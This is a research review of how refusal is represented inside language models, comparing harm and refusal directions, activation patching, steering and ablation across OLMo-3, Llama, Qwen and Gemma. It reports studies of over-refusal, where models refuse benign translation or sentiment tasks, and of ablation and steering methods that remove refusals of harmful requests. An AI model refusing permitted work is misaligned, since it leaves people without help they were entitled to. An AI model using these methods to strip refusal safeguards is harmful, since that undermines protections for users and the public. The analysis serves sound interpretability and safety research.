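In OLMo-3, the refusal direction of the finished chat model has a cosine of 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model. Estimates from two halves of the data agree almost perfectly, so noise doesn't explain the low figure. It is still higher than chance would usually produce, since 95% of comparable random directions have a cosine below 0.07. Directions for moral content change much less in fine-tuning and keep a cosine of about 0.76 with their earlier form. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that moral understanding comes from pretraining and that the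 refusal mechanism is mostly new.

The comparison is slightly biased against refusal because the moral directions come from ordinary words, while the refusal direction comes from a template token whose role the model probably learns mainly in post-training. The low cosine is also consistent with the earlier finding that a chat model's refusal direction works in its base model, since a model can respond to a direction it seldom produces. Post-training also changes harm representations. In *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, harm directions from late pretraining steered the chat model only modestly, while those from any post-training stage worked much better.

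To find out what refusal responds to, Reblitz-Richardson used a form of activation patching on 42 pairs of matched requests. An illustrative pair asks for help embezzling an employer's funds without getting caught and for help handling the same funds honestly. Copying the whole activation $a'$ from one request into the run on the other, in place of $a$, changes two readings at the decision token: one for refusal and one for moral judgement. The test then copies only the part of the difference that lies along $k$ directions for moral content,

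$$a \leftarrow a + P_k(a' - a),$$

where $P_k$ keeps the component along those directions and removes the rest. The table shows how much of the full effect remains.

| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

In OLMo-3, patching in more moral content keeps changing the model's judgement, but the effect on refusal levels off after three directions. Copying the harm direction alone reproduces 33% of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this to mean that refusal depends on harm and does not depend on most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

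The results only partly support the first half of that interpretation. If the harm direction accounts for a third of the effect, something else accounts for the rest, and about 76% of the effect lies outside the 16 moral directions. The gap between judgement and refusal is also uncertain, with one estimate at 0.21 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.39). The test measures an internal reading in OLMo-3, which refuses only about 17% of the most severe requests on a graded scale, so the result is weak evidence of when the model actually refuses.

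Llama 3.1 is the exception. Its moral directions reproduce 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, compared with 59% for the harm direction alone. Ablating Llama's refusal direction also lowers its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, whereas ablating random directions leaves it at about 75%. In OLMo-3, ablating the refusal direction barely affects moral judgement. Qwen falls somewhere between the two, but 19 pairs were too few to say where.

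This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues, who found the clearest separation between harm and refusal in the same Llama model. Both results could hold if refusal in Llama depends on a broader assessment of the request, of which harm is only one part. Raising the harm signal alone would then often fail to cause refusal. In that case, the harm signal would be separate from the refusal decision, but that decision would still depend on the model's judgement of the request.

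When Reblitz-Richardson began GPT-OSS's written reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven such requests. Arguments that a request was harmless reversed six out of ten refusals. The samples are small, but they suggest that a reasoning model can still change its decision after reading the prompt, even when its end-of-prompt activations appear to have settled it.

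### Why some studies find the two directions aligned

In GPT-OSS, the harm direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction from later in the sequence have a cosine of 0.16, close to the 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2. Results differ for tool use. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied whether models call a web-retrieval tool when a request is harmful. In all seven of their models, the direction for a harmful operation, such as explaining how to produce a controlled substance, points against the direction for calling the tool, so harm is aligned with the decision to withhold the call.

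This kind of disagreement can come from the token at which researchers read each direction or from the sets of prompts they contrast. In GPT-OSS, the cosine between the two directions rose from 0.16 to 0.977 when Reblitz-Richardson took both from the instruction token. Reblitz-Richardson treats the high value as close to tautological because the refused requests were mostly the harmful ones, so the two contrasts overlapped. The cosine was 0.49 inside the model's written reasoning, where the contrasts overlapped less.

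A small calculation that treats harm and refusal as completely separate reproduces this range. Suppose harmful requests move the activations 1 unit along a harm axis at both tokens, and refusing moves them 3 units along a perpendicular refusal axis, but only at the end of the prompt. Suppose also that the model refuses no harmless requests.

| Harm direction from | Refusal direction from | Prompts contrasted for refusal | Share of harmful requests refused | Cosine |
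|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of instruction | End of prompt | Harmful only | Any | 0 |
| End of instruction | End of instruction | Harmful and harmless | Any | 1 |
| End of prompt | End of prompt | Harmful only | 90% | 0.94 |
| End of prompt | End of prompt | Harmful only | 10% | 0.29 |

In the second row, the cosine is 1 because both contrasts measure harm, even though the instruction token contains no refusal signal. Restricting the refusal contrast to harmful requests, as in the third row, doesn't solve the problem. The harm direction is $(1, 2.7)$ because harmful prompts differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in usually leading to refusal. In the last row, the same axes give a cosine of only 0.29 because refusals are rare.

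Rodríguez and colleagues extract their directions as shown in the last two rows of the table. Even if harm and refusal had separate axes, we should expect the cosine between their extracted directions to be high in chat and lower in tool use, where models refuse less often.

Directions can also look aligned at the decision token because activations there vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in the four models that Reblitz-Richardson studied. Two random directions in a 15-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.26 in magnitude, far more than in the full space. At OLMo-3's decision token, 5% of comparable random pairs exceed 0.41.

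The low cosines between harm and refusal directions taken at different tokens are weaker evidence of separation than they seem. Activations at the end of the instruction and at the end of the prompt vary along different dimensions, so two directions could have a low cosine even if they represented the same thing. A useful control would be to measure the cosine between the harm directions at the two tokens. If it were also about 0.1, then the 0.1 between harm and refusal would show only that the tokens differ.

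The choice of token and contrast does not easily explain the result for one of Nawal and colleagues' models, Mistral 7B. They measured both directions at the last input token and restricted the tool-calling contrast to requests with a harmful operation, so the third and fourth rows apply. In six models, a harmful operation made calls less likely, which alone would tend to align harm with withholding the call. In Mistral 7B, it made calls about 6 percentage points more likely, which should have had the opposite effect, but the harm and tool-calling directions still pointed against each other. This suggests that, among the harmful requests, those with a stronger harm signal were less likely to lead to a call. The evidence is thin, because Mistral called the tool for only 8% of harmful requests. Withholding a call is also not the same as refusing, since Mistral gave a harmful answer in 64.5%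 of the cases where it made no call.

Token position and the choice of contrast can therefore account for most of the disagreement, and cosines alone can't show how separate harm and refusal are. Better evidence comes from cases where one changes without the other. Such cases occur in several models, although in Mistral and Qwen a strong harm signal usually leads to refusal.

### What the view predicts for a new task

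If recognition is shared and refusal is a separate decision, recognition should carry over between tasks more fully than refusal. A harm direction from chat should separate harmful from harmless translation prompts about as well as it does in chat, and harmful content should move the activations about as far. The refusal threshold could still be much higher in translation. Raising the harm signal in a translation prompt to its chat level might then change the model's answer to a question about harm without making it refuse. On the shared-mechanism view, the model should refuse. Safety training on chat requests could lower the threshold in chat and leave it unchanged in translation.

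Reply inversion is a small test across tasks, because it puts the request inside a classification question. Zhao and colleagues extracted their harm direction from direct instructions, yet it also changed the model's answers to this question. The refusal direction had an effect too, but it produced a negative answer instead of the refusal it would have produced in chat.

Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. This is the reverse of the pattern that the view predicts across tasks, but the two patterns are compatible, because the harm that the model has to recognise changes with the topic but can stay the same when only the task changes. A study that used weapons requests in chat and fraud requests in translation could therefore mistake a difference between topics for a failure of recognition to carry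 over between tasks. A fair test has to keep the harmful content the same in both tasks.

A test of this view also has to measure harm and refusal in the same models. Gupta and colleagues found that refusal directions from chat and from tool use have cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.80 in their Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models, but only 0.39 in Command-R and 0.21 in Llama. If harm recognition is shared and refusal is a separate decision, harm directions from the same prompts should agree much better than this in Command-R and Llama. If they agreed just as poorly, the difference between chat and tool use would begin at recognition.

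## The view that refusal is bound to the task

The low cosine between the chat and tool-use refusal directions in Llama also fits the task-bound view, which holds that the model has no general way of refusing. Under the separate-decision view, the task can also affect refusal, but mainly by changing how readily a harm signal leads to it. We would still expect, under that view, the same refusal direction in every task when the model refuses.

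There is good evidence that models represent tasks internally and that these representations control what the models do, but much weaker evidence that the representations control refusal.

### Task vectors

Language models can pick up a task from examples. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model compresses such examples into a single vector. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow in a middle layer. This saved activation is the *task vector*, and the dummy query keeps information about corn out of it. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the task vector.

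Across 18 tasks and seven models, the transplant preserved about 80–90% of normal accuracy. Without examples or a vector, the models reached only 10–20%. The vector could also override examples of a different task. When the examples in the prompt showed how to find the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised 77% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built similar vectors from attention heads. They averaged each head's output $\bar a^{\,t}_{lj}$ (head $j$ in layer $l$) over prompts that demonstrated task $t$. They then pasted the average into prompts with shuffled example answers, which no longer revealed the task, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. A small set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads had the largest effects across tasks, and the sum of their averages is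 the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{(l,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{lj}.$$

Adding this vector about a third of the way through the network, with no examples in the prompt, raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. Adding it in late layers did little, so Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers later computation instead of supplying the answer directly. If refusal is part of that computation, the task could affect it.

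Later work complicates this account by suggesting that a model may represent the same task differently depending on how the user specifies it. The early studies defined tasks by example, whereas refusal studies usually define them by instruction. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted working vectors from instructions too, but in Llama 3.1 8B only four of the 20 most influential attention heads were the same for both methods. *Translation Heads* (2026) extends patching from single words to whole sentences in newer models, but still puts example translations in the prompt.

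Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found that a simple classifier could identify the task in Llama 3.2 3B from the activation at the last token of the examples with 100% accuracy, but replacing that activation never changed the task. Replacing the activations of all the example answers at layer 8 worked 94% of the time for one pair of tasks, but averaged 16.7% over all 56 pairs. Adding a full stop to the capitalised word blocked transfer, so Cheng and Zhang argue that the model stores templates for the form of the output. Their null result doesn't quite contradict the earlier studies, because the single positions they report are the end of the examples and the start of the query, while Hendel and Todd's teams intervened at the last token of the prompt.

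### From a task to a refusal

A small example shows how a task could acquire its own refusal. Suppose the residual stream contains a harm feature $h$ and a translation feature $t$, each either 0 or 1, and two neurons read them:

$$n_1 = \max(0,\, h - t), \qquad n_2 = \max(0,\, h + t - 1).$$

The neuron $n_1$ is active for harmful content outside translation, and $n_2$ only for harmful content within it. If each neuron writes along its own direction and both directions lead to refusal, ablating $n_1$'s direction removes chat refusals but not translation refusals. Without $n_2$, the translation feature would switch refusal off, as the separate-decision view allows. The task could also act at the very end of the network, by making French words more likely than "I cannot" even when a refusal signal is present.

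A direct test would be to add a translation vector to a question that the model refuses, then check whether refusals fall while the harm reading stays the same. No published study appears to have done this, so the link between task vectors and refusal is an inference.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) come closest to this view in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They took hazardous-knowledge questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused when asked openly and added four possible answers to each. The probability that the reply began with "I", which nearly always opens a refusal in this model, was about 0.5. When they also told the model to reply with only a letter, the probability fell to about 0.05. They then ablated the ten attention heads that most favoured answer letters, which raised the probability of "I" from below 0.01 to about 0.05. The same intervention had no such effect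 in Qwen3 8B.

The instruction clearly affects refusal, but the head ablation reveals little about task vectors. The heads lie in roughly the last quarter of the network, far later than the layers where task vectors work. The team chose them because they raise the scores of answer letters, so removing them makes every other opening word more likely, including "I". The team also ablated random heads for comparison, but that doesn't control for this effect.

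*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) uses activation patching between a question that the model answers and a statement with the same content that it refuses. Copying the activations of 22 tokens at layer 52 from the question into the statement removed the refusal in all seven validation cases. In the cases used to choose the layer, copying only the final position removed four or five refusals, and copying only the punctuation removed none. The form of a request can therefore change refusal through activations spread over many tokens, though the copied activations carry every difference between the two prompts, not just a task representation.

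A task could intervene between harm recognition and refusal. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass made a refusal word more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone at the output. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) places refusal after the model's representation of the persona it is playing. A task representation might have a similar influence.

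### Over-refusals within task clusters

The main evidence that refusal is bound to the task comes from Maskey and colleagues, who make this claim only about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They describe the refusal of harmful requests as task-agnostic, which fits the shared-mechanism view.

Their main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and five task frames: sentiment analysis, translation, rephrasing, decrypting ciphers and answering questions from a supplied document. They classed a refusal to perform a benign task as an over-refusal even if the text was harmful, a judgement that is open to dispute. At each layer, they computed two directions from the final token:

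$$r_{\text{harm}} = \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \mu_{\text{benign, answered}}, \qquad r_{\text{over}} = \mu_{\text{benign, refused}} - \mu_{\text{benign, answered}}.$$

To measure clustering, they used the silhouette score. For each prompt, it compares the mean distance $a$ to prompts in its own group with the mean distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

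Grouping prompts by task gave a score of 0.45 at layer 12, while grouping them by refusal within each task gave at most 0.17, at a later layer. Over-refused prompts lay among the answered prompts of the same task, not in a separate refusal region.

As in the two-dimensional example from the first section, such clusters are compatible with a refusal direction that is the same in every task.

The more relevant evidence is the cosine between the over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions, which was 0.41 at layer 17 and indicates partial overlap. The mix of tasks probably affects this figure, though. Every over-refusal came from sentiment analysis or translation, but these two tasks supplied only 64 of the 157 answered benign prompts. Unless the averages were balanced by task, the over-refusal direction partly reflects the difference between those two tasks and the others, ciphers and document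 questions. In the appendix, which uses more tasks, the cosine is 0.67 for Llama and 0.90 for Gemma 3 4B, where the two kinds of refusal look almost the same.

The paper also asks how well one direction can summarise the separate directions from each task.

| Model | Over-refusal directions captured | Harmful-refusal directions captured |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
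| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

This is better evidence that harmful-refusal is task-agnostic than the success of the pooled harmful-refusal direction. As the paper acknowledges, the pooled direction is task-agnostic by construction, because it is averaged over prompts regardless of their tasks. Averaging would produce such a direction even if refusal were represented differently across tasks.

Llama's 46.9% still indicates considerable agreement between tasks. If six directions of equal length all had the same cosine $c$ with one another, the best single direction would capture $(1+5c)/6$ of them. The Llama figures would then correspond to cosines of about 0.36 for over-refusal and 0.76 for harmful-refusal, both far above chance.

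Noise could explain part of the gap between them. Suppose refusal moves activations by a distance $d$ in exactly the same direction in every task, and individual prompts vary around their average with total variance $N$. If each direction comes from $n$ refused prompts and the noise in the answered prompts is negligible, the cosine between estimates from two tasks is roughly

$$\cos \approx \frac{d^2}{d^2 + N/n}.$$

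With $N=20$, a shift of $d=1$ measured on 15 prompts gives a cosine of 0.43, while a shift of $d=2$ on 60 prompts gives 0.92. These values of $d$ and $N$ are invented, but over-refusal shifts are short in Llama, and most tasks have few over-refusals. Comparing directions from two halves of each task's data would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

### Two tasks, then twelve

All 48 over-refusals in the main data come from translation (28) and sentiment analysis (20). Llama never refused the benign cipher or document prompts, and the team didn't count rephrasing as a benign task. The claim that over-refusal varies across tasks was therefore initially based on a comparison of two tasks.

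The appendix adds seven more frames, for a total of twelve and 3,725 prompts. The table covers the frames with a reported over-refusal rate.

| Task frame | Benign prompts | Over-refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword identification | 645 | 155 | 24.0% |
| Translation | 49 | 18 | 36.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 47 | 13 | 27.7% |
| Conversational reply | 186 | 17 | 9.1% |
| Message drafting | 186 | 12 | 6.5% |
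| Text continuation | 186 | 11 | 5.9% |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 186 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Character shuffling | 186 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Word shuffling | 186 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Ciphers and document questions | 90 | 0 | 0% |

The extra frames only partly answer the objection. Over-refused prompts again lie within their task clusters, so the pattern isn't limited to translation and sentiment analysis. But two-thirds of the 233 over-refusals come from keyword identification. According to the text, refusals in the three open-ended frames (reply, drafting and continuation) count as harmful-refusals, but the table lists 40 of them as over-refusals. Without those 40, keyword identification accounts for 155 of the remaining 193. The extension therefore adds one benign task with enough refusals to estimate a direction well, plus several that the model almost never refuses.

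The rates show that the frame strongly affects how often Llama refuses, but the separate-decision view also predicts this, through different refusal thresholds.

Patching could have shown whether different components cause refusal in different tasks. Maskey and colleagues copied the output of one attention head at a time from an answered prompt into a refused one. The three most effective heads, in layers 29 and 30, each turned only 3 of 49 over-refusals into answers. None of the 15 heads they list did so for any of 10 refusals of harmful prompts, but with so few cases, a head's true success rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

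Maskey and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on distributed, task-specific circuits. The low flip rates from patching single heads fit a distributed circuit, but they don't show that it is task-specific, because patching one head would have just as little effect on a shared circuit spread over many heads. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports that a local patch is enough to turn a refusal into an answer, while turning an answer into a refusal takes patches across a wide context. Maskey and colleagues patched in the easier direction, but they replaced only one head's output, which is much less than the full residual state that *Broken Symmetry* transplants.

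Llama models may also be unusually hard to patch. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes swapping the outputs of harm-detecting heads between harmful and neutral prompts in six models. In five of them, the swap accounted for 19.5–34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' output in one direction and 39.4–70.6% in the other. In Llama 3, the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%.

### Steering each task separately

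If over-refusal differs by task, a correction made for each task should work better than a general one. Maskey, Yadav and colleagues (2026) developed a task-specific correction in *SafeConstellations*. They put safe and harmful texts into the same five task frames, which gave 1,047 prompts, and set aside a quarter for testing. For each task $t$ and layer, they computed a difference-in-means direction $v_t$ from the refused prompts to those with acceptable answers. They then kept the five layers per task where this direction was longest relative to the spread of the prompts. When a new prompt arrives, the method estimates its task and intervenes only if the confidence of that estimate is high and the task is on a list of benign ones. It then picks about four layers where the activation is relatively close to the refused average and adds a small step along $v_t$. The step is larger when the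 activation looks more like a refusal.

The published rule for estimating the task scores each task by how much closer the prompt is to that task's answered average than to its refused average. A translation prompt that the model is about to refuse would usually get a negative score for translation, so an unrelated task could easily score highest. But the best run steered 85.4% of the samples, so the code presumably uses a different rule.

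On 270 test prompts, the method cut the over-refusal rate from 17.77% to 4.81% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.15% to 2.96% in Qwen1.5 7B. Accuracy on a subset of MMLU did not change in either model. The next table gives the Llama rates as numbers of prompts and compares versions of the method.

| Steering in Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusals left | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 46.57% |
| Full method | 13 | 46.57% |
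| Task-specific, final layer only | 16 | 46.57% |
| Task-specific, without the alignment adjustment | 18 | 46.57% |
| Not task-specific, strong | 19 | 43.66% |
| Not task-specific, weaker | 45 | 39.20% |

Strong steering that ignored the task removed 29 over-refusals, compared with 35 for the full method. Task-specific steering had a clearer advantage in output quality. The strong general version sometimes produced garbled translations or repeated a single word, and it lowered MMLU accuracy. But it also used fixed layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making steering task-specific.

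The method may also have been tuned on the same prompts used to evaluate it. The appendix lists 28 over-refusals in translation and 20 in sentiment analysis as the basis for choosing Llama's layers. The total of 48 matches the number of over-refusals in the test set, whereas a training set three times as large should contain roughly 140. The main data in the over-refusal geometry paper have the same 28–20 split, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

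*SafeConstellations* also argues from clustering. At layer 16, refused and answered prompts had silhouette scores of 0.158 for sentiment analysis and 0.143 for translation, but only 0.094 with all tasks combined. The score could drop this way even if refusal had the same direction in every task. If every prompt in the two-dimensional example sat exactly at its group's average, the silhouette score for harm would be 1 within each task but about 0.46 with the tasks combined, even though the harm direction is the same in both tasks.

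The geometry paper compares this task-conditioned method with ablation of the general harmful-refusal direction.

| Intervention | Over-refusal rate | Harmful-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| Global ablation | 25% | 20% |
| Task-conditioned steering | 0% | 30% |

Task-conditioned steering did better than global ablation on both measures, but it still removed more than half of the harmful-refusals. Global ablation also removed more than half of the over-refusals. If refusal were strictly bound to the task, a direction from harmful-refusals shouldn't affect over-refusals this much, unless it came partly from the same tasks. That may have happened here, since the harmful-refusals include sentiment and translation prompts. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of task-conditioning, because global ablation uses a direction from harmful-refusals while task-conditioned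 steering uses directions from over-refusals. It would be fairer to compare task-conditioned steering with a single over-refusal direction pooled across tasks.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tested a general over-refusal direction in ordinary chat. They extracted one vector $w$ from safe requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, and removed its overlap with the harmful-refusal vector $\hat v$:

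$$w' = w - (w\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama 2 7B answered.

| Vector ablated | Harmful requests | Safe requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| Harmful-refusal vector | 93.0% | 100% |
| Over-refusal vector | 46.1% | 100% |
| Over-refusal vector without the overlap | 3.1% | 65.6% |

A single vector can therefore correct many over-refusals without information about the task, while only slightly reducing refusals of harmful requests. It worked less well in some other models, such as Llama 2 13B, where it raised the share of these safe requests answered from 5.5% to only 26.7%. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) goes further and treats over-refusal as a shift along the ordinary refusal vector. Prompts that lie further along that vector need a proportionally larger correction before the model answers.

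The over-refusals in Wang and colleagues' examples are all direct requests, so their vector generalises across topics within one kind of task and could still fail on translation prompts. A much more direct test of the task-bound view would be to extract the vector from direct requests and ablate it on translation and keyword prompts. If over-refusals persisted on those prompts, but a vector extracted from the same task removed them, over-refusal would depend on the task in the way Maskey and colleagues propose.

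## Whether different directions mean different mechanisms

Refusal directions differ with the prompts they come from, and the three views disagree about what this shows. Maskey and colleagues, for example, found over-refusal directions that vary between tasks but are consistent within each task. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) bases its case for partly distinct mechanisms on a weak cosine similarity between harm directions and directions for an attack's success, along with differences in transfer and stability. The cosine adds little to that case, because a direction is usually a mixture of features, and two mixtures can point different ways even if the same feature causes refusal in both.

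### One refusal feature in two mixtures

Suppose refused prompts differ from harmless, answered ones in up to three features: a general refusal feature, a harm feature and a feature for missing information. In that order, harmless prompts average $(0,0,0)$, requests for help with a crime average $(3,4,0)$, and incomplete requests, such as a request to summarise an article that the user forgot to attach, average $(3,0,4)$. The last two averages are also the refusal directions for their kinds of prompt, and their cosine is

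$$\frac{3\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 4}{5\cdot 5} = 0.36.$$

Now suppose the model refuses whenever the refusal feature exceeds 1.5 and ignores the other two. Both kinds of refusal then have the same mechanism. Adding ten units of either direction to a harmless prompt raises the refusal feature by 6, so either direction causes refusal. But ablating the crime direction removes only part of the refusal feature from an incomplete request:

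$$(3,0,4) - 1.8\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0) = (1.92,\,-1.44,\,4).$$

The refusal feature is still above 1.5, so the model still refuses. If we instead ablate the average of the two directions, $(3,2,2)$, crime requests move to $(0,2,-2)$ and incomplete requests to $(0,-2,2)$, and the model stops refusing both. So even when a single mechanism produces both kinds of refusal, their directions can have a low cosine similarity, and ablating one direction can fail to stop the other kind of refusal while ablating their average stops both.

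The same directions could also come from a model with two mechanisms. Suppose the first feature has no effect, and the model refuses if either the harm feature or the missing-information feature exceeds 1.5.

| Intervention | One mechanism | Two mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10 units of either direction to a harmless prompt | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ablate the crime direction on incomplete requests | Refuses | Refuses |
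| Ablate the pooled direction | Answers both kinds | Refuses both kinds |
| Ablate the first feature alone | Answers both kinds | Refuses both kinds |
| Ablate the harm feature alone | Refuses both kinds | Answers crime requests only |

Steering and cross-ablation, in the top two rows, can't distinguish the models. Pooled ablation can, but only because the threshold is 1.5. At 2.5, it would remove both refusals in the two-mechanism model as well. The tests in the last two rows are more reliable, but they require knowing the features, and a researcher usually starts with only the directions.

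Real directions can differ this much even when they concern the same behaviour. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) extracted steering directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, using the same examples in seven prompt formats that varied in whether they included an answer, an instruction or five worked examples. Directions from the same examples in different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet no format clearly steered better than the others. Large fresh samples in one format gave directions with cosines above 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the low cosines. The formats had similar effects only on average, however, and steering moved about a third of the test items the wrong way.

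### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline, using Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some prompts ask for hate speech, help with a crime or other harmful material. Others leave out necessary information, have no definite answer, ask for something a text model can't do, or treat the model as a person. For each set, the team contrasted 32 refused prompts with 32 harmless prompts that the model answered.

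In Gemma, the refusal directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Those for hate speech and crime were nearly parallel, at 0.92, while the direction for incomplete requests had a cosine of 0.13 with one for general safety refusals. Directions from separate samples of the same kind of refusal had cosines of about 0.98, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between kinds.

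However, nearly all the directions use the same pool of harmless prompts. The direction for incomplete requests therefore includes whatever distinguishes them from complete ones, whether or not it causes refusal, as in the three-feature example. Another comparison suggests that these directions contain much besides refusal. When the team contrasted harmless prompts that the model refused with those it answered, the resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual one.

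The directions reflect more than topic. Joad and colleagues took the prompts used to extract a direction and rewrote them to keep their topic but invite a different kind of refusal. They then extracted a new direction from the rewritten prompts and steered the model with it. In the clearest case, refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewrites had no such effect.

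### Does steering work like one control knob?

Although the directions had low cosine similarity, Joad and colleagues found that steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. They describe the directions as a single control knob, with the choice of direction mainly changing how the model refuses. Depending on the direction, Gemma refused to explain how to steal money from an old lady on the grounds that it was an AI with no body, that stealing was wrong, or that it was not a lawyer.

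At the strengths used in the main results, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything. Any two directions that do this will look identical, so the similarity could be a ceiling effect. The appendix gives results at lower strengths. The table shows the percentages of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts that the models refused. The strengths are on different scales in the two models.

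| Model and strength | Crime direction: harmful / harmless | Human-likeness direction: harmful / harmless | Incomplete-request direction: harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 30 | 98 / 66 | 95 / 38 | 92 / 38 |
| Gemma, 60 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 66 | 94 / 47 |
| Llama, 1 | 60 / 31 | 55 / 31 | 46 / 30 |
| Llama, 2.5 | 100 / 100 | 88 / 85 | 65 / 70 |

The directions clearly differ in their effects at equal strength. In Gemma, adjusting the strength removes some of this difference, since the human-likeness direction at strength 60 has almost the same effect as the crime direction at 30. That supports a weaker version of the claim, in which every direction acts on the same mechanism but some have a larger effect at a given strength. Even in Gemma the evidence is limited, because the model already refuses nearly all the harmful prompts at these strengths.

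Llama fits the claim less well. With the crime direction, it refused 60% of harmful prompts and 31% of harmless ones. With the incomplete-request direction, at a strength that had a similar effect on harmful prompts, it refused 65% of them and 70% of harmless ones. A difference in steering strength can't explain the gap on harmless prompts. In Qwen, the incomplete-request direction left both rates near their unsteered level of 50%, even at the strength used for the main results. The measurements are somewhat noisy. Without steering, both rates should be 50% on this test set, but Llama's appendix figures start at 44% and 26%.

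Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves can be told apart at moderate strengths, but maintain that the directions share a trade-off between the two kinds of refusal across the whole range. That claim seems roughly right for Gemma but too strong for Llama.

The effect of steering on the stated reason for refusing also varies by model. When steered along the human-likeness direction, Gemma cited its limitations in every refusal the team classified, whereas Llama and Qwen most often cited safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that the directions for refusing from lack of knowledge and for refusing on safety grounds both generally raised refusal rates but led to different stated reasons. The increase ranged from large in Llama to small in Gemma.

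Identical curves would still not establish a shared mechanism, because both versions of the three-feature model refuse when either direction is added.

### What ablation removes

Joad and colleagues report in the main text that most directions derived from a single kind of refusal removed few refusals from a mixed test set, while a direction pooled over all 11 kinds removed 87% in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. They conclude that the kinds share a substantial refusal component.

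The appendix doesn't support the description of those pooled figures. The 87% is for a direction from a single dataset, WildGuardMix, and the other two figures are the best of five samples from a pool the team had filtered for short questions and plain refusals. The table gives the appendix results as percentages of refusals removed.

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
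| Single kind, median of 11 | 6.5 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Single kind, best of 11 | 91.8 | 39.8 | 14.1 |
| Equal numbers from all 11 kinds, average of five samples | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Filtered pool, average of five samples | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| Curated prompts from WildGuardMix alone | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

Pooling still beats the typical single-kind direction, but it isn't necessary, since the curated WildGuardMix direction does about as well as the filtered pool or better. One of the 11 single-kind directions also comes from WildGuardMix, but it removed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma. The reason for this gap is unclear, because different samples from WildGuardMix gave nearly identical directions in Gemma (cosine 0.98). The choice of sample also mattered in Qwen, where directions from equal numbers of all 11 kinds removed between 17% and 64% of refusals.

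The weak WildGuardMix direction removed only 2.5% of Gemma's refusals even on safety and content-policy prompts, the group it came from. Its failure on other groups therefore isn't evidence of whether refusal has one mechanism or several.

In one experiment, ablating a single safety direction in Gemma removed all 47 refusals in each of the tests for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics. It left 34–45% of refusals in place for requests that were incomplete, indeterminate or unsupported, or that treated the model as a person. The remaining refusals could come from a second mechanism, or from one refusal feature that the safety direction only partly captures.

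Some of these prompts also give the model little to comply with. For example, a text model can't transcribe a missing recording, even without a refusal mechanism. The classifier also sometimes counts a request for clarification as a refusal. *Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs*, a blog post, has a similar problem. Ablating a safety direction in Llama 2 7B did not remove refusals of "policy" prompts, but one of those prompts asked for secret refusal keywords, which the model may not have had. The post also found cosine similarities from 0.32 to 0.79 between directions for five kinds of harm and concluded that refusal is not a single direction. In a follow-up, *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, the same team says it can't yet prove that geometrically distinct components are causally distinct.

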